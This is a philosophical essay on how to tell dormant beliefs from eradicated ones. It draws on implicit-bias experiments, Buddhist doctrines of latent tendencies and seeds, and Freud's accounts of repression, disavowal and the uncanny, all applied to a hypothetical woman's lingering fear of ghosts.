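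This is more radical than saying that Ana is in between believing and not believing in ghosts. Schwitzgebel thinks the pattern for that belief is clear enough, and that a person may match only part of it. On Crane and Farkas's view, nothing in Ana has to correspond to the belief, even partly.

They also think that philosophers are too quick to explain conduct by belief. Someone who favours men when hiring may be fully convinced that women are just as able, but feel more comfortable around men. Ana, too, might just dislike old houses. This warning is useful, but it changes little for the therapist. Even if "belief" is part of a simplified model, she can still find out whether Ana's fear responds to information about ghosts, and that will affect how she treats it.

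### Can the fear combine with new premises?

The philosopher Stephen Stich described beliefs as inferentially promiscuous, meaning that they combine freely with other beliefs to produce new conclusions. Associations don't do this. You may think of pepper whenever you think of salt, but as Levy points out, nothing follows from that, even if you also believe that too much salt raises blood pressure.

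A good test would give Ana a premise on which inference and association lead to opposite reactions. Mandelbaum describes an experiment by Gawronski and colleagues that worked in this way. They taught people to dislike a stranger, then told them that this stranger disliked somebody else. If bad feelings simply added up, people should have disliked the other person too. Instead their automatic reactions to that person were favourable, as though they had reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. (The researchers did not find this effect in a second experiment, where people learned who disliked whom before they had feelings about either.)

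Suppose, then, that Ana's grandmother always said that ghosts keep away from any house with a grave in the garden. Ana spends an evening alone in an old house, wearing a heart monitor, and after an hour a friend rings to mention that there is a grave under the apple tree. There are three main possibilities:

- *She calms down.* She has apparently combined the news with her grandmother's rule and concluded that there is no ghost in the house. A bare habit of fearing creaks and shadows would not produce this result, so it would count in favour of a surviving belief.
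- *She becomes more frightened.* That suggests an alief, since graves are frightening and nobody needs to infer anything to find them so. But one failure to draw a conclusion proves little. She may have forgotten the rule.
- *Nothing changes.* Her fear may have nothing to do with ghosts, and the therapist should ask about burglars.

Even the first result would not be conclusive, because people also reason about things they know are fictional. Someone reading a vampire novel may relax when the heroine remembers that vampires can't come in uninvited, without believing in vampires. It would help to check whether Ana also uses the rule when she is not frightened. If she pays more for a holiday cottage because it has a grave in the garden, she is treating her grandmother's rule as information about the world. It would also help to compare her with a cousin who heard the same stories and never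 believed them.

Levy's account suggests also testing whether Ana's fear responds to the word "not". Ana could write "not haunted" on a card and pin it to the bedroom door. She should write the card herself, because people seldom say a house isn't haunted unless somebody thinks it is, so she might reasonably take a friend's card as a sign that somebody does. If news of the grave calmed her but her own card made her nervous, "patchy endorsement" would describe her state rather well.

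### Does it change with reasons or with practice?

Mandelbaum proposes a test based on how a state changes. He argues that there are only two ways to break an association. You can present one thing repeatedly without the other until the link fades, or you can pair it with something that arouses the opposite feeling. Argument should have no direct effect, so if an argument does change someone's reaction, that reaction can't depend on association alone.

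He thinks that implicit biases pass this test. In one study, Briñol and colleagues gave people either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors, mentioning such professors equally often in both versions. Only the strong arguments improved people's automatic reactions to African Americans. In another study, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants saw 240 pairings of the tribes with good or bad words, and others were just asked to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and the other savage. Both groups formed equally strong automatic preferences. Later pairings designed to undo the preferences failed, but asking people to suppose the reverse weakened them.

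*Am I A Racist?* uses the same work on invented tribes as evidence *against* calling these states beliefs. When the experimenters told participants that they had confused the two groups, the participants reversed their stated opinions but not their automatic ones, which should also have reversed if they were beliefs. The two readings are easy to reconcile if the automatic preferences respond to reasons a little, but not enough to count as beliefs. The real disagreement is then about how much a belief must respond to reasons, which the experiment does not settle. These preferences were also new and concerned people who do not exist, whereas Ana's fear is about thirty years old.

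To apply the test to her, we need to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of practice. A few nights in an old house would not separate them, because each quiet night gives her practice at staying calm and is also evidence that the house has no ghost. It would be better to try reasons and practice one at a time.

The therapist could start by seeing whether a reason reduces Ana's fear without any practice. When Ana was seven, she saw a figure in the hall, and she has never reconsidered what it was. Suppose her aunt now tells her that the figure was the aunt, coming home late in a pale coat. If Ana is then much less afraid, even in old houses she has never visited before, a reason has changed her fear without anyone weakening the link between creaks and danger. That suggests a belief was behind the fear, though the aunt may only have replaced a frightening picture in Ana's memory with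 a harmless one.

If the aunt's story makes no difference, Ana could next try listening at home to recordings of creaking stairs every evening for a month. This would give her practice at hearing the sounds but no new evidence about ghosts, because she knows they are recordings. If she can then sleep in old houses, her fear was probably a habit.

Both treatments might work if she has a habit as well as some remnant of the belief. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if methods other than conditioning can change implicit biases, then the standard associative theory and its recent rival are both false. In Ana's case too, showing that reasons affect her fear would not show that only reasons affect it. If her fear disappeared overnight, that would be little evidence that it came from a belief, since the Stanford Encyclopedia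 of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias* cites an argument by Madva that associative states can also change rapidly.

### Beliefs that resist reasons

The obvious objection to this test is that many beliefs also resist reasons. In Mandelbaum's example, someone believes in aliens and is sure that, if they exist, they will dance at the Washington Monument tomorrow. When none appear, he believes in them more firmly than before. Nobody would conclude that he had never believed in them.

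Mandelbaum accepts the point and limits his test. If a state changes in response to reasons, it is more than an association, but we learn very little if it doesn't change, because irrational people have beliefs too. The fragmentation theory adds another reason for caution, since if Ana's aunt tells her story over lunch, Ana may revise only what is active at lunch. Before treating a failure to change as evidence, the therapist should have the aunt repeat the story in the old house after dark.

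Levy agrees that people often cling to beliefs against the evidence, especially beliefs central to their sense of who they are. But he thinks implicit attitudes fail to respond to evidence too often, and in stranger ways, to count as beliefs. In a study by Han and colleagues, children learned facts about a Pokémon character and then watched a video of other children getting them wrong. They rejected what the other children said, yet their automatic reactions to the character shifted anyway. This is unusual for a belief but not unheard of, and if Stammers is right about the overlap, no amount of unresponsiveness to evidence can prove that a state isn't a belief.

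Stubborn beliefs do usually have something to keep them going. The man who expects aliens may have told all his friends, and he would have to admit to having been a fool. Ana has no such stake in ghosts and would be glad to be rid of her fear, so if it persists after good reasons, that counts a little more against a surviving belief than his persistence does. (It would count for less if giving up the ghosts felt like disloyalty to her grandmother.)

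It would also help to know *how* she resists. Stubborn believers tend to explain away the evidence or forget it, as Price's unconscious believer did. If Ana hears about the pale coat and objects that it doesn't explain why the hall was so cold, she is reasoning like someone who still believes. If she instead says that it was obviously her aunt, but that she would still rather sleep at a hotel, she has accepted the explanation and is still afraid.

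## How did Buddhist philosophers separate latent views from eradicated ones?

Buddhist philosophers have argued for some two thousand years about people who have given up a belief but may still be disposed to it. The belief that interested them is that there is a self, meaning a lasting inner owner of a person's thoughts and actions. They think nearly everyone assumes this and that it is false. In Pali, the language of the Theravāda Buddhist canon, this mistake is called *sakkāyadiṭṭhi*, or identity view. An *arahant*, someone who has completed the Buddhist path, no longer makes it and never will again.

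An ordinary woman may have no thought of a self while she gives rice to a beggar or sleeps without dreaming, and an arahant could do the same things in the same state of mind. Buddhist philosophers agreed that she would return to her belief in a self by evening and that he would not. They disagreed about what made this true of her while she was giving the rice.

### The baby on his back

The best-known passage is in the *Mahāmālunkya Sutta*, a discourse in the *Majjhima Nikāya*, which is part of the Buddhist canon. A monk named Mālunkyāputta correctly lists five "lower fetters" that bind people to suffering: identity view, doubt, attachment to rules and observances, sensual desire, and ill will. The Buddha rebukes him anyway. In the translation titled *The Longer Exhortation to Māluṅkya*, he warns that members of other sects could object by citing the example of a baby boy. Identity view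 cannot arise in the baby because the thought of an identity does not occur to him, but he already has a latent tendency to it. The Buddha makes the same point about the other four fetters.

According to the ancient commentary, as given in a note in dhamma.gift's *Majjhima Nikāya*, Mālunkyāputta's mistake was to believe that the defilements (greed, hatred, false views and the like) fetter a person only while they are active in him. If he were right, the baby would be free, and so would the woman with the rice until her next selfish thought.

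Buddhists call the latent tendency an *anusaya* and the active outbreak a *pariyuṭṭhāna*. Later commentators added a third level, at which an outbreak leads someone to do or say something wrong. In *Abhidharmadipa with Vibhasaprabha Vrutti*, P. S. Jaini derives *anusaya* from a verb meaning "to lie". A discourse in the Pali text on Pure Dhamma uses a word from the same root for a baby's position, so the tendency lies in the baby much as the baby lies on his bed. Later in the discourse, the Buddha describes a trained disciple who is freed from the fetter of identity view only when he gives up both the view and the tendency to it.

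The baby is an awkward example of a dormant belief because he can't yet think "this is my self", so he seems never to have had the belief. In Audi's terms, he is at most disposed to believe it, and perhaps not even that, since prompting him would have no effect for several years. But the Buddha's followers accepted rebirth. They thought he had been an adult many times, had made an adult's mistakes, and had brought the tendency with him from those lives. If they were right, he has something like a dormant belief. Anyone who rejects rebirth has to read the passage as a claim about how human minds develop, in which case the baby has only an inborn readiness to form the belief.

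A latent tendency can still have effects. Anālayo's *The Underlying Tendencies* (2018) discusses a teaching in which the Buddha says that consciousness can settle on whatever a person intends, plans, or has an underlying tendency for. Even if the person intends and plans nothing, the tendency is enough. It is a little like the belief that leads Frise to go to the market without his ever thinking it.

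### Greed in a generous moment

From about the second century BCE, scholars of the Abhidharma, the systematic analysis of the Buddha's teaching, described the mind as a series of momentary events. Waldron argues in *A Buddhist theory of Unconscious Mind (ālaya-vijñāna)* that their rigor in doing so made it hard to explain how anything in the mind persists unnoticed. They also held that wholesome and unwholesome states cannot occur in the same moment. So if the woman's greed is present while she gives away the rice, her thought isn't wholesome, but if it is absent, nothing seems to distinguish her from the arahant.

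The ninth chapter of the *Kathāvatthu*, or *Points of Controversy*, records the Theravāda school's side of a debate with the Andhakas and some others, who thought that latent tendencies are separate from the mind and, unlike thoughts, are not about anything. That would solve the problem, because something outside the mind can't spoil a generous moment. The Theravādins reply that if a tendency is not about anything, it must be matter, a sense organ or its object, or *nibbāna*, the unconditioned state in which suffering ends. Their opponents admit that it is none of these. The Theravādins also argue from particular tendencies. When sensual desire breaks out, it is always desire for something, so it would be odd if the tendency to it were directed at nothing.

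Both sides accept that an ordinary person still has her latent tendencies while she is thinking something good. In their best argument, which comes up again in the eleventh chapter, the Theravādin's opponents reason that these tendencies aren't joined to the good thought, so they must be independent of her mind. The Theravādin answers that both sides also say she still has lust at that moment. By the same reasoning, lust would be independent of the mind too, and he assumes nobody wants to say that.

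This is a fair debating point, but it doesn't explain much. We can call a woman lustful while she is thinking about charity, just as we can say a sleeping woman runs a six-minute mile. An opponent could agree and conclude that "lust" can mean either a feeling or a standing condition, which is more or less what he was saying about tendencies. The baby is also a problem for the Theravādin. If the baby has no notion of identity, it is hard to see how his tendency to identity view could be *about* identity.

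The dispute also had a moral side. Tan notes in *Anusaya* that the Theravādins' opponents took tendencies to be merely latent and therefore karmically neutral. He thinks this contradicts the early teachings. It also comes close to Mālunkyāputta's mistake, because it implies that nothing is wrong with a person while their tendencies are dormant.

Theravādins explained what it means to have an underlying tendency. In a Pali commentary that Waldron quotes, the defilements count as underlying tendencies because the person has not abandoned them. Similarly, a debtor still owes money while she is asleep because she hasn't paid it, though nothing in her body or mind is the debt. But a tendency is supposed to help produce greed later, whereas a debt doesn't make anybody do anything by itself. It is therefore natural to look for something in the person now that will produce the greed.

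### Title deeds and seeds

The Sarvāstivādins, a rival school, explained the difference between dormant and eradicated greed through *prāpti*, or possession, which connects a person to her own mental states. They held that past and future things exist as well as present ones, so the greed a woman felt yesterday and the greed she will feel tonight are both real, though neither is operating now. Possession makes those states hers rather than somebody else's, much as a deed makes a field hers even when she is far away. Because possession is not a mental event, it can accompany a generous thought without conflicting with it. An arahant, a person who is fully liberated, has no such connection to greed.

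Jaini reports that the Vaibhāṣikas, the school's orthodox branch, therefore recognised no purely latent passions. For them a mind was unwholesome only while a passion was active. They defended possession by asking what else could distinguish a saint from an ordinary person when both were having everyday thoughts. But that difference was what needed explaining, and naming it does little to explain it. The fourth- or fifth-century philosopher Vasubandhu complained that nobody observes possession as we observe colours or anger, and that it has no effect from which we could infer it, as we infer the power of sight from seeing.

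Vasubandhu preferred the theory of the Sautrāntikas, who claimed to follow the Buddha's discourses rather than later treatises. In the fifth chapter of his *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, he defends their view that a passion is a tendency when asleep and an outbreak when awake. A sleeping passion exists as a *seed*, which is a person's capacity to produce the passion again, left by an earlier occurrence of it. The seed is not something separate from the person. He compares it with memory, since an experience also leaves a capacity to remember it, which a person keeps while thinking of other things. *A Buddhist Analysis of Affective Bias* (2019) sides with Vasubandhu against the Theravādins.

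A seed is therefore a disposition, like fragility, but one with a particular history. That history distinguishes a habitually greedy person from someone a salesman could talk into greed for the first time, but it doesn't distinguish a dormant belief from a readiness to relapse. If Ana's childhood belief left her able to believe in ghosts again on a bad night, she has a seed, but we could still argue about whether she believes in ghosts now. Vasubandhu didn't need to decide such cases, because he cared about whether the mistake could come back.

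The theory did not make clear where the seeds are when the mind is blank. Philosophers of the Yogācāra school proposed a second, continuous layer of mind, the *ālaya-vijñāna* or storehouse consciousness, which runs unconsciously beneath the momentary mental events and carries the seeds. Waldron presents this as a response to the problem the Abhidharma scholars had created for themselves.

### Burnt rice

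In an earlier chapter, Vasubandhu explains that the path of insight destroys seeds by changing the saint's "basis", roughly his body and mind, so thoroughly that the passions can no longer sprout in it, just as burnt rice grains cannot sprout. Worldly meditation, he says, only damages the seeds, so someone who practices it may go for years without anger and still be capable of it.

Burning a seed therefore removes its ability to sprout, much as toughening a glass makes it less fragile, whereas packing a glass only protects it. Vasubandhu used this account of destruction to argue against the Sarvāstivādins, who thought that some arahants could backslide. He reasoned that if a passion can arise in someone again, that person never destroyed it and so was never an arahant.

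This is a stricter standard than eradication usually has to meet. Ana could lose her belief in ghosts completely and still form it again if she saw a ghost. An arahant cannot acquire identity view again from any experience or argument, so he has lost both the belief and the capacity for it.

### The smell of the soap

Buddhists also recognised that people can lose a view but keep something that accompanied it. In another early discourse, a sick monk called Khemaka tells his elders that he no longer regards anything in his body or mind as a self, but still has the sense "I am". He compares himself to a freshly washed cloth that still smells of the cleaning salts. On the traditional scheme, people lose identity view at the first stage of awakening but keep the conceit "I am" until the final stage.

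Some schools held that traces remain even in arahants. They called these traces *vāsanā*, literally "perfumings", and thought that only a Buddha gets rid of them all. The standard example is Pilindavaccha, an arahant who addressed everybody as "wretch". When other monks complained, the Buddha told them that Pilindavaccha meant no harm by it. He had been born a brahmin, a member of the priestly caste, for five hundred lives in a row, and had got into the habit. In a later version of the story, he insults the goddess of the Ganges and repeats the insult when the Buddha makes him apologise. The insult is a residue because he still has the habit of speech but no longer feels the contempt.

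### A scholar with stage fright

Albahari (2014), in *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism*, examines the same gap using present-day theories of belief. She adapts Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Albahari's character, Mary Analogue, knows all the theory about the absence of a self, including what happens in the brains of arahants. When she goes up to the podium to lecture on it, she sees the famous philosophers in the audience and starts to tremble. People with this kind of fear are normally afraid for themselves, so some of the audience wonder whether she believes her own lecture.

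Albahari distinguishes two kinds of belief. A *judgement-based* or reflective belief is one that a person is ready to endorse when she thinks about it, and that she revises when the evidence changes. We ascribe an *action-based* belief from patterns in what someone does and feels, as we do with animals. Albahari counts either kind of evidence as sufficient for belief, so a person can hold two contradictory beliefs and know that she does. Mary Analogue has a reflective belief that there is no self and an action-based belief that she is a self. If she awakened, she would lose the second belief, and her feelings and conduct would then match the first. Albahari thinks she would then know more thoroughly what she already knew.

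When the first Mary leaves her room and sees blue, she learns what it looks like, but she had not been wrong about it before. Mary Analogue would instead be getting rid of an error. Albahari thinks this is why Buddhists can fairly describe awakening as a more correct view of the world, whereas someone who has the same conviction after taking mescalin is probably deluded.

This assumes that people can lose the sense of self and still function. The neurologist Antonio Damasio doubts it, because patients who lost theirs through conditions such as akinetic mutism could not look after themselves. Albahari replies that their brain damage may be the cause, and that Damasio has not studied meditators. She cites research in which people who had meditated for more hours showed less activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, when they heard emotional sounds. She admits that it is speculative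 to infer a complete loss of the sense of self from this, but she thinks the idea is testable. The inference does seem speculative, since reduced amygdala activity in a laboratory doesn't show that someone is never afraid.

### The lines that still look unequal

In 1991 the philosopher Richard Double raised an objection to a similar claim about free will, and Albahari considers how it would apply to hers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. After you measure them, one still looks longer, but you no longer believe it is, and you wouldn't cut a shelf on the assumption that it was. So you can have an impression without believing it. And if you did believe it at first, measuring the lines changed what you do as well as what you say. Perhaps the sense of self is likewise an impression that deceives naive people but not Mary Analogue.

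Albahari answers the first point by arguing that people believe their impressions by default. For example, we walk on the grass we see without first checking that it is there. The impression of being a self is powerful and persistent, and hardly anyone regards it as abnormal, so it is reasonable to suppose that most people believe it.

In reply to the second point, she argues that the two cases differ in how people respond to evidence. Measuring the lines changes how you behave towards them, but people whom philosophy has convinced that there is no self go on craving and fearing as much as everybody else. She suggests that these reactions may have evolved to help us survive, which would make them slow to respond to argument. She also suggests that nobody can inspect the self as they can measure the lines, because the self is supposed to be what does the observing. In this case, she adds,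 the impression and the belief consist of the same cravings, so neither can go without the other. She therefore thinks that long meditation would remove the belief by wearing down those cravings, but that a better argument would not.

Albahari's premise about people who deny the self is a conjecture. She says there is little evidence that they are any less attached to themselves, but she cites no study comparing them with people who accept a self. She also weakens the premise in a footnote, where she allows that philosophical reflection can make a notable difference to the sense of self and gives Derek Parfit's account of his own case as an example. If many philosophers were like Parfit, the self would have more in common with the two lines than she supposes.

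### Belief, alief or basic wiring

If Albahari is right that argument does not change the fear, a critic can say that anything so unresponsive to argument is an alief and was never a belief. Albahari answers by comparing two visitors to Gendler's glass walkway who both judge it safe. The first is nervous and steps hesitantly, but walks out. The second has a phobia, feels that her life is in danger, and tries desperately to get off. Albahari thinks that the first visitor has aliefs that only influence what she does, while the second believes that the walkway is unsafe. She likens people who deny the self to the second visitor, because craving drives their whole reaction when something bad is about to happen to them.

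She would probably say that Ana believes in ghosts. One of her examples is Kla Han, a physics student from a Thai village who knows that there are no ghosts but won't take a short cut through a graveyard at night until a hypnotist cures him. She says that before the cure he has an action-based belief in ghosts. On this view, whether Ana has a belief or only an alief depends on how strong her fear is. She would have an alief if she only shivered on the stairs, but she has a belief because she books a hotel. However, a strong enough habit of fear could also lead someone to book a hotel. Or Ana may be avoiding the fear itself, which is unpleasant whether or not there are ghosts.

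Albahari sees a further difficulty with the belief that one is a self. We usually ascribe an action-based belief to people if they act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. That test doesn't work here because, on the Buddhist account, ordinary desiring already presupposes the belief. She therefore suggests that it is a *framework belief*, an idea she takes from Wittgenstein. Framework beliefs are assumptions that people rely on in forming their other beliefs and hardly ever state, such as that the world existed before they were born. But something that basic might instead be part of how the mind is built. Albahari concedes that if Damasio is right that nobody can lose the sense of self without serious damage, this would count against calling it a belief, at least for those who think beliefs must be open to revision.

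In the older Buddhist scheme, people at the first stage of awakening have destroyed identity view but can still be conceited or irritable. Mary Analogue's stage fright alone would therefore not show that she had kept the view. Like Khemaka, she might have lost it but kept the sense "I am". Albahari leaves little room for this possibility, because she infers the belief from the fear.

One of Albahari's critics agrees that Buddhists are diagnosing a delusion, but sees no need for a separate illusion. If the sense of self already includes the conviction that one is a self, it doesn't need a belief to anchor it. For this critic, the delusion is a story that people tell about themselves to explain features of their experience, such as their memories seeming to belong to one continuing person. This view is simpler, and it changes what we should expect awakening to remove, because the story could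 stop while those features of experience stayed the same. In an early account, the Buddha injures his foot on a piece of rock and feels severe pain but no distress. If the critic is right, wincing at an injury isn't evidence that someone believes in a self.

### The elder and the elephant

Buddhists have long known that meditators can be wrong about having awakened. Albahari writes that other members of the monastic community, especially teachers, check such claims by watching how a person reacts to different situations over time. Any anger, fear, pride or lust counts as a reliable sign that the person has not awakened, so Mary Analogue would fail this test because of how she reacts at the podium.

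Buddhaghosa, a Theravāda scholar of the fifth century, describes a more active test in his *Path of Purification*. An elder named Mahānāga had been so calm for sixty years that he believed he was an arahant. His pupil Dhammadinna, who was an arahant, asked him to create an elephant with his meditative powers and make it charge at him, trumpeting. Mahānāga did so, then jumped up to run away from it. Dhammadinna caught him by the hem of his robe and asked whether an arahant could be frightened. His sixty years of calm had not shown that Mahānāga's fear was gone, because nothing in that time had provoked it.

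The test can also fail people who should pass. A teacher who had just met Pilindavaccha would have heard contempt whenever he spoke and concluded that he was proud. To judge him fairly, the teacher would have to find out whether he meant the word, for instance by checking whether he was slower to help the people he called wretches. In the story, the Buddha settles the matter by looking into Pilindavaccha's past lives, which Ana's therapist cannot do.

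## How did Freud separate repressed beliefs from destroyed ones?

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought a therapist could learn a good deal about a patient's past from the patient's hesitations, dreams, and slips of the tongue. Freud is best known for claiming that people keep ideas they have pushed out of mind. But he also thought that a person can destroy an old idea, surmount it, or somehow keep it and give it up at the same time.

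### More than a repression

Freud (1924) contrasted repression with destruction in "The Passing of the Oedipus-Complex", a short paper in his *Collected Papers* that was later translated as "The Dissolution of the Oedipus Complex". The complex is roughly a small boy's wish to take his father's place with his mother, and Freud wanted to know why the wish ends. On his account, adults threaten to cut off the boy's penis if he keeps playing with it, and at first he doesn't believe them. When he sees that a girl has no penis, he decides that people can lose them and starts to take the threat seriously. To protect himself, he turns away from the wish. He takes on his father's authority instead of competing with him, and this becomes the core of his conscience. His desire for his mother turns partly into ordinary affection.

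Freud was willing to call this turning away repression, but he thought that in the ideal case it went further, to "a destruction and abrogation of the complex". If the boy only represses the complex, it persists unconsciously in the id, the part of the mind where Freud located the instincts, and later does him some harm. Freud's distinction is very nearly the one between a dormant belief and an eradicated one, though he was writing about wishes.

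Freud's story about castration is now in doubt. Even Eagle (2013), who writes from within psychoanalysis, says in *A New Look at Unconscious Processes* that anthropological, sociological and animal research raises serious questions about the Oedipus complex. The distinction between repression and destruction doesn't depend on that story, but it needs a better test than later illness. A man who stays well may have destroyed his complex, or he may have repressed it and, like the elder Mahānāga in his sixty calm years, never met anything that provoked it. After-effects don't distinguish the two cases either, because on Freud's account even a man who has destroyed his complex keeps a conscience and a fondness for his mother that grew out of it.

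### Does anything in the mind perish?

Six years later, in *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud suggested that nothing once formed in the mind can perish, and that all of it could resurface in the right circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out the destruction he had allowed in 1924 and implies that a complex that seemed to be gone would only be well hidden.

Freud soon retreated from the literal version, conceding that the mind might erase some old material beyond recovery. He then claimed only that preservation is the rule rather than the exception.

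It may also be possible to accept both claims without weakening either. Freud was discussing forgetting when he said that nothing perishes, so perhaps the memory of a wish always survives, even when the complex is destroyed. After long analysis, a grown man might remember that he once wanted to marry his mother but no longer want to, even unconsciously.

The literal claim would be of little use to a therapist, because whenever she failed to find an old belief, someone could say that she hadn't gone back far enough. Experiments in which animals recover fears they seemed to have lost support the idea of preservation better than Freud's evidence did, but they can't show that *everything* survives.

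### Keeping a belief and giving it up

In his 1927 essay on fetishism, Freud described a boy who believes that women have penises and then sees that they don't. Freud said that the boy both keeps the belief and gives it up, so it survives only in a changed form. As a compromise, another object, the fetish, comes to stand for what he thought was there. Freud called this *Verleugnung*, or disavowal, in which a person resists something he has perceived, whereas repression keeps an unwelcome idea out of consciousness. Freud insisted that the perception persists and that the boy must work hard to keep disavowing it.

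We have already met two ways of making sense of the apparent contradiction in "kept and given up". Mandelbaum could say that the boy has contradictory beliefs in different fragments, and Schwitzgebel that he is in between believing and not believing. Freud adds that we should be able to find the compromise somewhere in the person's life. Suppose Ana hangs her grandmother's charm over the bed, says that it is only a decoration, and can't sleep in an old house without it. The charm would allow her to deny that there are ghosts while taking precautions against them. That would be weak evidence of disavowal, since the charm might also help her sleep by reminding her of her grandmother.

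### The uncanny as a test

Ana's history is closest to what Freud, in *The Uncanny* (1919), called surmounting a belief. He gave two explanations of why some things seem eerie. Readers often confuse them, but the philosopher Mark Windsor (2020) separates them in *Freud on the Uncanny*. Freud traced a few uncanny things, such as severed hands and the idea of being buried alive, to repressed childhood wishes and fears. Most of his examples, including ghosts, doubles, waxworks and strange coincidences, belong to a different theory. According to this theory, we or our ancestors once believed that the dead return and that wishes can kill. We have surmounted these beliefs, but we are not quite sure of our new ones, and the old ones "still exist within us ready to seize upon any confirmation". We get an uncanny feeling when something seems to confirm the old beliefs.

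One of Freud's patients, for example, was annoyed to find an old gentleman in his favourite room at a spa, and said he hoped the man would have a stroke. Two weeks later the man had one. The patient found this uncanny, presumably because for a moment it looked as though his wish had caused the stroke.

Windsor stresses that a surmounted belief is not unconscious. The person can say what the belief was, and only her attitude to it has changed. An analyst doesn't have to decode anything, since on this theory a ghost doesn't stand for something else.

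Freud said that anyone who had completely shed such beliefs would not feel this kind of uncanniness, however odd the coincidence or suspicious the noise. His theory implies that a convinced believer shouldn't feel it either. Windsor's example is a keen ghost-hunter, who may not find an apparition uncanny. The feeling requires what Freud called a "conflict of judgement" about whether the incredible thing might be possible after all. He thought fairy tales are not uncanny because readers accept from the start that magic works in them, so this conflict doesn't arise.

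Freud once had such an experience himself. *Explaining Freud's concept of the uncanny* (2019) quotes Carl Jung's account of it from his autobiography. In 1909 the two men were talking when a loud crack came from the bookcase beside them. Jung said it was paranormal, Freud called this bosh, and Jung predicted a second crack, which came at once. Freud stared at him aghast. Over the following days Freud investigated and heard the bookcase make the same noise many times, never in connection with his thoughts. He wrote to Jung that his credulity, "or at least my readiness to believe", had vanished once Jung was gone.

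If Freud was credulous, he retained some of the old belief, but if he was only ready to believe, he may have had no such belief before the bookcase incident with Jung, when he nearly formed one. His horror fits both descriptions. Windsor's reading of the theory has the same ambiguity. He compares surmounted beliefs to "something like partial dispositional beliefs", but in his example he does not believe in ghosts, though he would entertain the idea if he saw one floating down a corridor. In Audi's terms, that is at most a disposition to believe.

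A person may not need to have ever held a belief to have the uncanny feeling associated with it. The Oxford University Press article raises the question of whether someone who has never believed in ghosts could still find an apparition uncanny, and it is hard to see why not. Freud found a silly magazine story about a table whose carved crocodiles seemed to come to life remarkably uncanny, though he had presumably never held any belief about carved crocodiles. He would have answered that the old belief was more general and that everybody inherits it, so there is nobody who has never held it. But Windsor reports that the biological theories behind this answer are largely discredited. He also cites research in which children as young as three reliably classed ghosts and witches as make-believe. In the same research, however, many four- and six-year-olds who were left alone with a box in which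 they had imagined a creature admitted wondering whether it was really there.

Windsor (2019), in *What is the Uncanny?*, defines the uncanny as an anxious uncertainty about what is real, caused by an apparent impossibility. The definition doesn't mention former beliefs. It makes the feeling depend on what a person now thinks is possible, so Ana's cousin, who never believed in ghosts, should find a moving shadow about as uncanny as Ana does.

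So the therapist should test both cousins, preferably in a well-lit kitchen with other people present, because Freud attributed the effects of silence, solitude and darkness to a childhood anxiety that most of us never quite lose. If a cup slides across the table and the cousins are equally unnerved, we can't infer anything about Ana's old belief from her reaction. If she is much more unnerved, her history is probably the reason, but it might have left her with an alief rather than the belief. The test is more informative if she shows only a calm interest in the cup. Since she sincerely denies that there are ghosts, that would be fairly good evidence that the belief has gone, provided she hadn't already guessed that someone was pulling a thread.

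### Is a dormant belief only a capacity?

Freud assumed that an idea can remain mental while nobody is conscious of it. The philosopher John Searle thought this made no sense. As Eagle reports his view, if you take the consciousness away from a mental state, nothing mental is left, only brain states that can cause conscious ones. William James had a similar worry in 1890. He thought that accepting unconscious mental states would let psychologists believe whatever they liked, and that apparent examples were either brain processes or conscious thoughts that people had immediately forgotten.

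Jerome Wakefield replies that a state is mental because it represents something. Brain states can represent things, so they can be mental without being conscious. Eagle also points out that Freud, late in life, was inclined to look for the essence of the mental in bodily processes, which is surprisingly close to Searle's view. Much of the disagreement is about which brain states should be called "mental".

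If Searle is right, Price's belief about when Rome was founded is a capacity of his brain to bring the date to mind with conviction. That capacity seems to be all he needs to hold the belief while he is asleep or thinking about something else, and he would lose the belief if he lost the capacity. Searle's objection therefore does not undermine the idea of a dormant belief as such.

A capacity to produce a conscious conviction is not enough to identify a dormant belief, though, because Audi's dispositions to believe are also such capacities. We also have to specify how the person acquired the capacity and what triggers it. And it must be a capacity to *believe* the thing, not just imagine it, since Ana can picture a ghost on the stairs whenever she likes.

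Freud thought repressed ideas cause symptoms while they remain unconscious, so for him they had to be more than the capacity Searle describes. Searle can reply that the brain state causes the symptoms directly, with no thought involved. That leaves open the factual question of whether the brain state that frightens Ana is the same one that could make her believe in ghosts again.

### The dispute over repression

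The view that thoughts survive when we stop being aware of them is older than Freud. Erdelyi, in *The unified theory of repression* (2006), finds it in the work of Johann Herbart, who argued in the 1820s that consciousness has limited room, so ideas displace one another. A displaced idea enters what Herbart called a "state of tendency" and may come back when circumstances change. Freud added a motive by proposing that people push out ideas they cannot bear.

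The psychologist David Holmes reviewed the laboratory research in 1974 and 1990, and suggested abandoning the concept of repression because no experiment had confirmed it. Erdelyi thinks Holmes was looking for the wrong thing. Textbooks say that repression is unconscious and suppression is deliberate, but Erdelyi traces this rule to Freud's daughter Anna, in 1936. Freud generally used the two words interchangeably. In 1915 he defined repression simply as keeping something out of consciousness, and some of his patients did this on purpose. When Freud told one of them, Lucy R., that she was in love with her employer, she agreed and said she hadn't known, or rather hadn't wanted to know, and had tried to drive it out of her head.

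If deliberate avoidance counts as repression, there is a good deal of evidence for repression. Erdelyi cites work going back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which people gradually forgot memories they intentionally avoided. They recovered some of this material when they kept trying to recall it, and some of it affected them indirectly in the meantime. In 2004, Michael Anderson and colleagues found that when people stopped themselves from retrieving a memory, areas at the front of the brain reduced activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the memory became harder to recall.

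A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that repression is unconscious. Erdelyi remarks that if repression is the same as suppression, everybody believes in it. Holmes doubted that people keep things from themselves without knowing it, and Erdelyi's review does not show that they do. Erdelyi says that none of the experiments Holmes considered tried to establish that the process was unconscious, and that a 1998 review of the tests psychologists use to measure defence mechanisms found none that had established it. So Holmes had weaker grounds for rejecting unconscious repression than he thought, but nobody had good evidence for it either.

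These studies are also mostly about memories, and someone who forgets a nonsense syllable hasn't stopped believing anything. If Ana had pushed ghosts out of her mind every evening since she was twenty, the research suggests that the thought of them would have become harder to recall, but not that she would have stopped believing in them. She might even have protected the belief by never examining it.

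### Looking without asking

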